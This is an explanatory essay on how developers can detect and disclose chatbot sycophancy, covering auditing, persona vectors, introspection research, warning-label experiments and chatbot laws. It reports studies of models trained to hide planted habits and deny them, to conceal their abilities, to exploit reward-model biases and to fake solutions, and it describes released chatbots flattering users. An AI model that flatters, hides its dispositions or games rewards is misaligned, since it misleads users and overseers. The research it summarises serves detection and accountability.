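People also disagree about individual cases. In Pulipaka and colleagues' study, human graders' agreement with one another on sycophancy was 0.60, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The automated judge's agreement with human graders was 0.63 on a fresh set of conversations. A developer can therefore learn which of two candidate models flatters more under pressure, if the difference is large, but can't measure precisely how much either one does. That may be enough for Ivanković and Moles, who require only a fairly good idea of an arrangement's effects.

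### Searching for habits that have no name

A developer can have another AI system search a model for habits that no one has named. AuditBench, a collection of 56 models, tests how well this works. Each model was given one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as deferring to users or secretly favouring a country's interests, and then trained to deny it. An investigating agent questions the model freely, sometimes with extra tools, and submits ten guesses about what is wrong with it.

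In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the available tools. The agent succeeded 59 per cent of the time with the best one, an add-on that makes the model describe its own habits, 53 per cent with the next best, and 44 per cent with the best tool that reads a model's internal activity. An audit counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right, so a developer would still have to test each guess. In an earlier exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, none of the ten detection methods reliably identified the models that researchers had trained to hide their abilities.

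These models were harder to audit than an ordinary chatbot because they had learned to conceal the habit, but they were easier in another way. Someone had put a specific fault in each one, so the researchers knew when the agent had found it. With a released model, researchers have no such answer to check against, and a mild tendency to take the user's side may look like good manners.

A developer can narrow the search by comparing a model before and after an update. Both versions answer the same prompts, and the developer looks for any systematic difference, including ones no one has named. Small changes are easy to miss because they can look like chance variation. When Pulipaka and colleagues reran their sycophancy test on the same models, the failure rates moved by 3 to 5 percentage points.

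The developer can also study the change in the model's weights. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an updated model's weights as the original weights plus a difference, and aims to have the model report how that difference affects its behaviour.

A comparison of this kind cannot reveal faults that both versions share. If OpenAI had compared HH, the update it withdrew in April 2025, only with GG, the version it restored, it might have noticed the extra flattery in HH. But GG would have looked like a healthy baseline, even though Altman considered it too sycophantic as well.

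### Reading the model's internal activity

Some researchers look inside the model for a direction, often called a persona vector, that corresponds to a trait. The model's internal activity for each piece of text is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If agreeing with the user tends to move that point in a consistent way, the movement defines a direction.

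Yang and colleagues used such a direction to score training data. To find it, they took 450 prompts from the opinion test and ran each one twice, first with the answer that agreed with the user and then with the answer that disagreed. They subtracted the second set of activity from the first and averaged the results:

v = average of (activity when agreeing − activity when disagreeing)

The prompt was the same in both runs, so everything except the answer cancelled out. They scored any other text by measuring how far its activity pointed along v, compared with an average text's.

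A direction found in this way might only reflect something that happens to accompany agreement. To test this, the team added the direction to the models' activity while they answered 20 open questions from users with misguided beliefs, and had another model score the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. SmolLM3's score rose from 23 to 50 and Tülu 3's from 22 to 42, but Olmo 3's rose only from 27 to 28. Subtracting the direction lowered all three scores to between 16 and 17. The direction therefore has some effect on sycophancy, but a developer might not be able to rely on it to detect an increase in Olmo 3.

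A persona vector has an advantage over a benchmark because a developer can apply it to a single reply while someone is using the model, or track it during training. Yang and colleagues cite a finding by Moskvoretskii and colleagues that such vectors are largely formed and stable early in mid-training, the stage between pre-training and SFT. But identifying a vector requires pairs of answers that do and don't show the trait, so someone must already have named the trait. Persona vectors can therefore make sycophancy easier to monitor, and are much less useful for detecting a habit nobody has suspected.

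### Asking the model about itself

It would be far simpler if a model could report its own dispositions, and there is some evidence that it can. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, then asked the models about themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts that a model trained on examples of insecure computer code could state, "The code I write is insecure". The examples did not label the code as insecure, so the model must have connected what it had learned to do with a description of it.

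This ability is patchy. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that a very small change to a model's weights could produce it, but only for particular tasks. A model might therefore accurately describe its tendency to write insecure code but fail to report its tendency to flatter. Shenoy and colleagues found that, without help, Qwen3 models of three sizes described their trained habits correctly less than 10 per cent of the time, and that the larger models did no better.

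To improve on this, Shenoy and colleagues made hundreds of copies of a model and trained each to have a known habit, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or playing down fire risks. They then trained a single add-on, an introspection adapter, that made the copies describe their habits when asked. The adapter also worked on models unlike those it was trained on. One such model had learned 52 behaviours that exploit the biases of reward models. It reported two of them without the adapter and 16 with it, but never reported that it was trying to please a reward model, so a developer who relied on its reports would have missed the behaviours' common cause.

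The adapter was less successful with habits that were already in the original model. One planted habit was to give uniformly positive feedback only to people from Anthropic, and another was to fake solutions to impossible programming problems. When the researchers added these habits after training the adapter, the models reported them in 22 and 26 per cent of answers, respectively. When the adapter was trained on a model that already had the habits, the rates fell to 8 and 10 per cent. This is a problem for detecting sycophancy, much of which seems to arise before the last stages of training.

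Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter also often makes a model report habits it doesn't have, usually ones from the adapter's own training. Two models that had learned to hide their abilities reported doing so in 33.0 per cent of answers, but comparable models without this habit also reported it in 15.8 per cent. If one model in ten hides its abilities, a single such report would raise the probability that a given model does so from 10 to only about 19 per cent. That would be a reason to run a proper test, but a poor basis for telling the public that the model has a fault.

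### Does the report come from inside?

A model might describe itself correctly without having examined itself. For example, it might have learned to say that it tends to flatter people from the many articles about flattering chatbots in its training text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore requires a model's report about itself to be grounded as well as accurate, meaning that the report would change if the internal state it describes were different. The model must also not have worked out the answer by reading its own earlier replies.

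Lindsey tested this by inserting a concept into a model's activity and asking the model about it. Lindsey first recorded the activity in response to "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a representation of that word's concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activity, added the concept in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered yes, identified the concept, and did so before the injected word appeared in its reply.

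Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best setting. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one. So a claim to have noticed something was informative, but the lack of one wasn't, because the model usually missed the injection. Sometimes it denied noticing anything even though the concept appeared in its answer. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it said that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm.

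The wording of the question made a great difference. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model answered yes in 20 per cent of trials without an injection and 42 per cent with one. Just two of the 50 answers with an injection suggested that it had recognised the concept. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect in a different model, which usually denied that anyone had injected a concept. After the model was given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false reports increased by only 0.6 per cent. A flat denial may therefore reflect how the question was asked and what the model expects to be possible.

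Another of Lindsey's experiments is relevant when a user asks whether the model meant its praise. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had intended to say that. The model called it an accident. But if Lindsey first injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before that reply, the model accepted the word as its own. Its answer was grounded in its earlier internal activity, but Lindsey had put a false record of what it meant there.

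An injected concept lasts for one conversation, whereas sycophancy is a tendency across many, so a model could be good at noticing injected concepts and still not know how often it flatters people. To know that, it would need an ability closer to the one Betley and colleagues studied, but their experiments involved behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into the models.

### When the model agrees with the question

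Unlike a habit of writing insecure code, sycophancy can bias a model's answers about whether it has the habit. If a user asks, "You were just flattering me, weren't you?", a sycophantic model may say yes whether or not it is true, because the user seems to believe it. It may also say yes to "That was your honest opinion, right?" for the same reason. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) examines how tag questions like these affect sycophancy across 106 language models. Gupta and colleagues also cite work by Dubois and colleagues in which rephrasing a user's assertion as a question substantially changed measured sycophancy.

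A developer can check whether a model's reports about itself follow the wording of the question by asking about the same habit with opposite suggestions, in separate conversations. Half of the questions suggest that the model gives up correct answers when users object, and the other half suggest that it stands by them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model agrees with the first suggestion in 90 of 100 conversations and with the second in 80 of 100. It has reported the habit 90 times under one wording and at most 20 times under the other. That gap of at least 70 points comes from the wording, and averaging the answers would not give a useful estimate. Some models may tend to say yes to any suggestion, so the developer should also ask a neutral question that has the model choose between two descriptions, and vary their order.

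The developer has to compare the model's answers about a habit with its measured behaviour, because the model could produce the same false denial however the question is worded. The question must describe a particular situation, because a model such as Olmo 3 gives way to users at different rates in different situations.

The two models that Blank and colleagues trained with opposite labels would suit such an experiment, because one gave way to bare objections far more often than the other. If both described their response to a bare objection in the same way, their descriptions would not be grounded in their actual dispositions, even if they sounded plausible. Models of that size may be too weak to report on themselves at all, so a failure would not show that larger models would also fail.

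When a model fails the check with opposite suggestions, its answers are unreliable evidence of how it treats users. But the developer has still observed sycophancy directly, because the model changed how it describes itself to match the question. An ordinary user who asks only once doesn't see this change and gets just one answer, either a frank admission or a reassuring denial.

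## What disclosure can achieve when knowledge is partial

A model's account of its own habits is unreliable, so most of what the public learns about them has to come from the developer or from outside researchers. A developer can disclose something about a habit even if it didn't intend the habit. De Marco and Douglas distinguish three kinds of fact that people might want to know about a nudge. Environmental facts describe the setting, such as healthy food being placed at eye level. Effect facts describe how the setting affects people's choices, and nudger facts describe who arranged it, what they knew and what they wanted.

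The environmental fact about unintended flattery is how often the model flatters people, and the effect fact is that flattery makes them surer of themselves. There is no nudger fact of the usual kind, because nobody arranged the flattery to influence anyone. But the developer can still say what it wanted from the model, which training choices it made and when it learned of the result.

### What a developer can disclose

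At least five kinds of disclosure help meet the transparency condition, either by letting people find out about an influence or by letting the developer defend its choices publicly.

| What the developer discloses | Who can use it | Part of the transparency condition |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour it aimed for, as in a model specification | Regulators and critics | Public defence of the aim |
| The training choices it made | Auditors and researchers | Public defence of those choices |
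| The dispositions it measured, with their uncertainty | Users in summary, auditors in full | Finding out about the influence |
| What it did not test | Regulators and auditors | Finding out where knowledge stops |
| Notice that the model has changed | Users, and researchers who can repeat their tests | Finding out in time to react |

Readers can easily mistake a specification for a description of how the model actually behaves. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy throughout April 2025, so a user who relied on it would have expected frank answers from a model that in fact flattered users. A specification is more useful to a regulator, who can hold the company to its stated aim.

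Training choices mainly interest specialists, and even they may not see the effects. The Olmo team published its training data, but reading it would not have revealed the habit of giving way. A later search of the same data, described in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), also failed to find the habit there, even with a probe of the model's internal activity. The openness was still worthwhile because it helped other researchers find the cause.

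Measurements of a model's dispositions come closest to showing users what is influencing them, provided the developer explains the test. Disclosing gaps in testing is useful too. In April 2025 OpenAI could truthfully have written that it had no release test for sycophancy, which would have alerted regulators and journalists to a known risk. A company can't list everything it hasn't tested, but it can report whether it has tested for each habit that researchers have already named.

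Telling users that a model has changed protects what they have learned for themselves. Someone who has worked out how far to discount a chatbot's praise will discount it by the wrong amount if an update makes the model more flattering or franker.

### A notice for Olmo 3

Suppose the Olmo team wanted to tell users about the habit that Blank and colleagues traced to preference training. A short notice for the checkpoint after DPO might read:

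> This model sometimes abandons a correct answer when you object to it. In a test with 1,000 easy multiple-choice questions, it switched to a wrong answer 32 per cent of the time when the user objected without naming another answer. Before preference training, the rate was 12 per cent. When the user named a wrong answer, the rate was about 97 per cent both before and after. Nobody intended this behaviour. The increase from 12 to 32 per cent seems to come mainly from the choice of models that wrote the training answers. The test did not cover opinions, personal advice or open-ended questions. If you doubt an answer, you can ask again in a new conversation without giving your own view.

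This is accurate, and it gives the user something to do. But the 32 per cent is an average that doesn't show how much the rate depended on the wording of the objection. Blank and colleagues report a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points, which covers only random variation in which questions were sampled. Adding this margin to the notice would make the figure look more exact than it is, because real users choose their own objections.

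The questions were also unusually easy. They came from the 7 per cent of a larger test that every model had answered correctly, and subjects such as marketing and high-school psychology were over-represented. On 500 other questions that the SFT model had answered correctly, it gave way 22.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent in the main test. Harder questions are a likely reason for the higher rate, though the mix of objections may also have differed.

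The sentence about personal advice is true of this test, but a reader might take it to mean there is nothing to worry about. Yang and colleagues tested the same checkpoint on personal questions and found sycophancy rates of about 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the measure. A developer would have to update the notice whenever someone else published such a result.

Even the comparison with the earlier stage could mislead. According to *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), Olmo 3's yielding rose most sharply during mid-training, soon after the developers introduced data containing instructions, with one index going from 0.24 to 0.59. The post-training that produces the ordinary chat model slightly reduced yielding in those tests. The notice could leave out the cause, but an auditor would then lose the detail most likely to help another team avoid the problem.

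The notice gives environmental facts and, in place of the missing nudger fact, says that nobody intended the habit. Its largest omission is the effect on people. It doesn't tell users whether the habit will lead them to believe more falsehoods, because the researchers tested the model with scripted objections, not with people. Adding all these qualifications would make the notice more accurate, but few users would read to the end. The developer could give users the short version and auditors the full results.

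### Four versions of a chat window

The best evidence on whether such notices protect their readers is the warning-label experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. Its 2,610 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with an approving version of GPT-4o, like the one in Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment. One group saw no label, and the others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The shortest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." Another warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the longest added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

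The shortest banner had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their view of it as objective and their wish to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. At the upper end, about 57 per cent of people who saw no label trusted the chatbot more than the average person who saw a warning did. The warnings didn't make people feel any less understood or cared for, and they didn't reliably change how far people felt in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

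The paper's title, which states that labels do not shift the chatbot's influence, is slightly too strong. The team decided in advance that an improvement smaller than 0.15 standard deviations would not matter. The results rule out an improvement larger than that in willingness to repair for the longest warning. For feeling in the right, the confidence intervals of the two explicit warnings extend to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20, so a small benefit remains possible. All four groups used the sycophantic model, so the experiment can't show what share of its influence a warning might remove.

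Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak results. Warnings may change what people think of a chatbot when they stop to assess it, while flattery works by making them feel understood. People also tend to believe that a bias affects others more than themselves, so they may assume a general warning is about somebody else. And a label might make users wrongly believe they understand the system, which could lead them to rely on it more.

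### An ideal reasoner who has read the warning

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, show that even a perfect reasoner would have difficulty, so the explanation may not be simply that participants didn't take the warnings seriously enough. They simulate conversations about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round, the user states an opinion, and the more strongly she believes something, the more likely she is to state it. The chatbot looks at two relevant facts, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. With probability π, it gives whichever answer will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, and it may invent the fact. Otherwise it picks one of the two true facts at random. The user then updates her belief by the rules of probability.

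The chatbot has no particular conclusion to promote, but its choice of facts can still mislead her. Suppose that vaccines are safe and she has just said that they are dangerous. A fact picked at random would support her mistake 40 per cent of the time. A flattering chatbot that never lies can pick a supporting fact whenever at least one of the two facts supports her, which happens 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²). If she thinks the chatbot is impartial, each supporting fact multiplies the odds of her view by 1.5. If she starts out 50 per cent confident, hearing twelve more facts for her view than against it makes her over 99 per cent confident.

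Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user reaches 99 per cent confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations at each level of π. Spirals were very rare when the chatbot was impartial, and happened half the time when it always flattered and could invent facts. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced spirals but did not eliminate them. Batista and Griffiths similarly describe sycophancy as biasing the evidence people see, and their number puzzle is a small example with real participants.

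The researchers then let the user know exactly how a flattering chatbot chooses its answers, which is more than any banner could tell her. She only had to work out how often this one flattered her. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 10 and 50 per cent. At higher levels, the chatbot flattered her often enough for her to recognise and discount it. A flattering chatbot that had to stick to true facts misled this informed user more often than one that could invent facts, probably because selected truths are harder to recognise as flattery.

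These results support disclosure more than the paper's title suggests, since the informed user did far better than the naive one. By the rules of probability, her chance of becoming 99 per cent sure of a falsehood is also at most about 1 per cent, averaged over all the levels of flattery she considers possible. A risk that small could still affect a great many people. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman's remark that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people.

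Real users reason less well than the simulated user, who learns only from the chatbot, but they can also ask a friend or look something up. Outside information doesn't always help, though. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy, but his delusion continued.

### Resisting an influence without knowing about it

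Knowing about a nudge is neither sufficient nor necessary for resisting it. De Marco and Douglas imagine a chief executive who secretly has the company cafeteria put expensive, unhealthy snacks at eye level. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years, looks for something healthier and buys it. Liliana is tempted, reminds herself why she is on a diet and walks on. Both resist the scheme without much trouble, though neither knows about it or could easily have discovered it.

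A critic might say that people who refuse the snacks without detecting the nudge are resisting the snacks and not the nudge, because resisting a nudge means intending to defy it. De Marco and Douglas reply that, on that definition, resistance would be morally unimportant. A weak nudge that people overcome without effort would count as hard to resist merely because they couldn't detect it.

A user whose accountant has already shown that the novelty business will lose money can likewise ignore the word "genius" without knowing anything about sycophancy. So an influence can meet the easy-exit condition, at least for some people, without meeting the transparency condition. But Jacob had made up his mind about food before he reached the cafeteria, while people who ask a chatbot whether they behaved badly in a quarrel are often still undecided. The flattery affects the judgement they would need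 to resist it.

De Marco and Douglas also doubt that transparency usually makes nudges easier to resist. Bovens expected nudges to work better when people are unaware of them, but De Marco and Douglas cite studies, mostly of defaults, which often found that disclosure left a nudge as effective as before. Disclosure could even strengthen a nudge. An employee who learns that the company chose a pension default to increase savings may treat it as expert advice. Similarly, a company that admits that its chatbot flatters users might seem candid and gain trust, although the explicit banners had the opposite effect. This doesn't weaken other reasons for transparency, such as holding someone accountable.

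### Better warnings or a better model

A banner that never changes is easy to ignore, so a warning at the right moment might do more. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research on timing, most of it about static media rather than conversations. Across 33 experiments with 37,075 people, teaching participants about misleading tactics in advance made them better at telling reliable content from unreliable. But in five other studies, people learned to recognise emotional manipulation without getting better at judging what was true, unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. People also tend to disregard warnings that interrupt a task.

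A timely warning would suit Olmo 3's habit of changing its answer when a user objects without giving a reason, because software could detect both the objection and the change. In a conversation about a quarrel, though, the software would have to judge whether the user deserved the model's approval, and even human graders often disagree about that.

Disclosure can also be worthwhile even if it protects no user directly. OpenAI's account of 2 May 2025 came too late for anyone who had taken bad advice from the April update, but it gave critics and lawyers specific decisions to question, such as adding the new reward signal. This kind of accountability depends on a few careful readers, so it can work even if millions of users ignore a banner.

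Correcting the model would protect people who never read a notice. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that it could present several perspectives on a conflict, or ask questions before taking a side. Users may like the corrected model less. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective chatbot 0.78 points lower on respect and 0.64 points lower on satisfaction than the ordinary version, on five-point scales. Such ratings measure what people enjoyed, not whether the answers helped them. They still give developers a commercial reason to keep the flattery, and are perhaps a sign that the objective version was colder than it needed to be.

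### Asking for criticism

Users can't opt out of a model's habit they haven't noticed. Noshin and colleagues want platforms to explain what sycophancy looks like, when it might help, what its risks are and how to request a different style. This would make opting out easier, but people who prefer a sycophantic model wouldn't do it. For that reason, Ibrahim and colleagues, in their three-week study, recommend changes to models as well as help for users.

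Asking for criticism can work, since instructions to put accuracy first greatly reduced sycophancy in some recent models. But the wording seems to matter. Blank and colleagues changed the system prompt of the SFT version of Olmo 3 to try to make it give way more often. Telling the model that it yields to social pressure and changes disputed answers raised the rate by 16 percentage points, while telling it that it was "extremely sycophantic" raised the rate by only 0.8. If describing the behavior also works better than labeling it when the goal is to reduce sycophancy, "keep your answer unless I give you a reason" would work better than "don't be sycophantic".

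A model that criticises a plan because the user asked for criticism may still be sycophantic. If it finds serious faults in good and bad plans alike, the user can learn no more about the plan from its criticism than from its earlier praise.

### What the label laws require

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to state clearly that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think otherwise, according to the text in ETO's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*. Operators must also tell known minors that they are talking to an AI. By default, they must repeat this at least every three hours and suggest a break, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that the law requires a disclaimer that companion chatbots may not be suitable for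 minors.

These notices are not about flattery, so a company can comply with California's law without warning users about sycophancy. The shortest banner in the warning-label experiment told people much the same thing as the state's basic notice, and it had no detectable effect. The law may still serve its own purpose, which is partly to stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a person.

New York bill S9051B doesn't require a warning label, although Ibrahim and colleagues cite it, alongside SB 243, as an example of proposals for such labels. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bans a dozen features in chatbots for minors, including outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". An operator can offer such features only after using an approved method to establish that the user is an adult. According to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with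 kids* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

The ban applies regardless of the operator's intent, so it covers flattery that nobody chose, but the text doesn't define flattery or sycophancy or set an acceptable rate. It applies to features that produce such outputs "at any point" in an interaction, so a single undeserved compliment might violate the ban. Since developers can reduce sycophancy but have not eliminated it, much will depend on any more detailed rules the attorney general issues. The text doesn't ban these features for adults or require that adults be warned about them.

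### Restating the transparency condition

The simplest revision would keep Bovens's watchful person but require them to be able to identify an influence's direction and rough size instead of the intention behind it. This fits unintended habits and keeps the focus on the people affected. But one user sees too few conversations to estimate how often a habit occurs, and has no frank version of the same reply for comparison. In practice the watchful person would depend on published tests, and the simulations suggest that even good information would leave some people misled.

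A more demanding version would require the developer to test for habits that researchers have already named, before and after release, and to publish the results, including any gaps. The developer would then have to correct any serious habit or explain publicly why it was keeping it. OpenAI promised much of this after the April update. The duty to explain also preserves part of the publicity principle, because a developer that never chose a habit would still have to try to defend its decision to keep it.

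Each part of this duty is open to objection. Tests miss habits that no one has named, and OpenAI itself warned that its evaluations "won't catch everything". Companies that choose their own tests can publish the ones that make them look good, but developers will train their models to pass any test that everyone must use. To correct a model, developers have to decide how much warmth is too much, and users disagree about that. Testing for a simple habit like Olmo 3's costs little, but running experiments on people before every update would cost much more.

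Developers could instead disclose the details only to auditors and regulators. California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, is a partial model (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, operators of companion chatbots must assess the risks to children every year and submit to an independent audit, but the audit reports stay confidential. Companies can be franker about reward signals and internal warnings if their competitors won't read them, and auditors can interpret results that would mean little to most users.

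A confidential audit would not meet Bovens's requirement that everyone, not just watchdogs, be able to detect a nudge. Schmidt's concern about power also applies, because users would have to trust both the company and an auditor whose findings they can't see. A public summary would help if it included the bad results.

Given the argument about Jacob and Liliana, we might require only that users can easily resist an influence, not that they can also detect it. De Marco and Douglas don't propose this. Users would be spared notices that may not protect them, but someone would have to measure how well people resist each new model's influence. Even if the average result were good, a few people, perhaps those who most need a frank answer, might hardly be able to resist.
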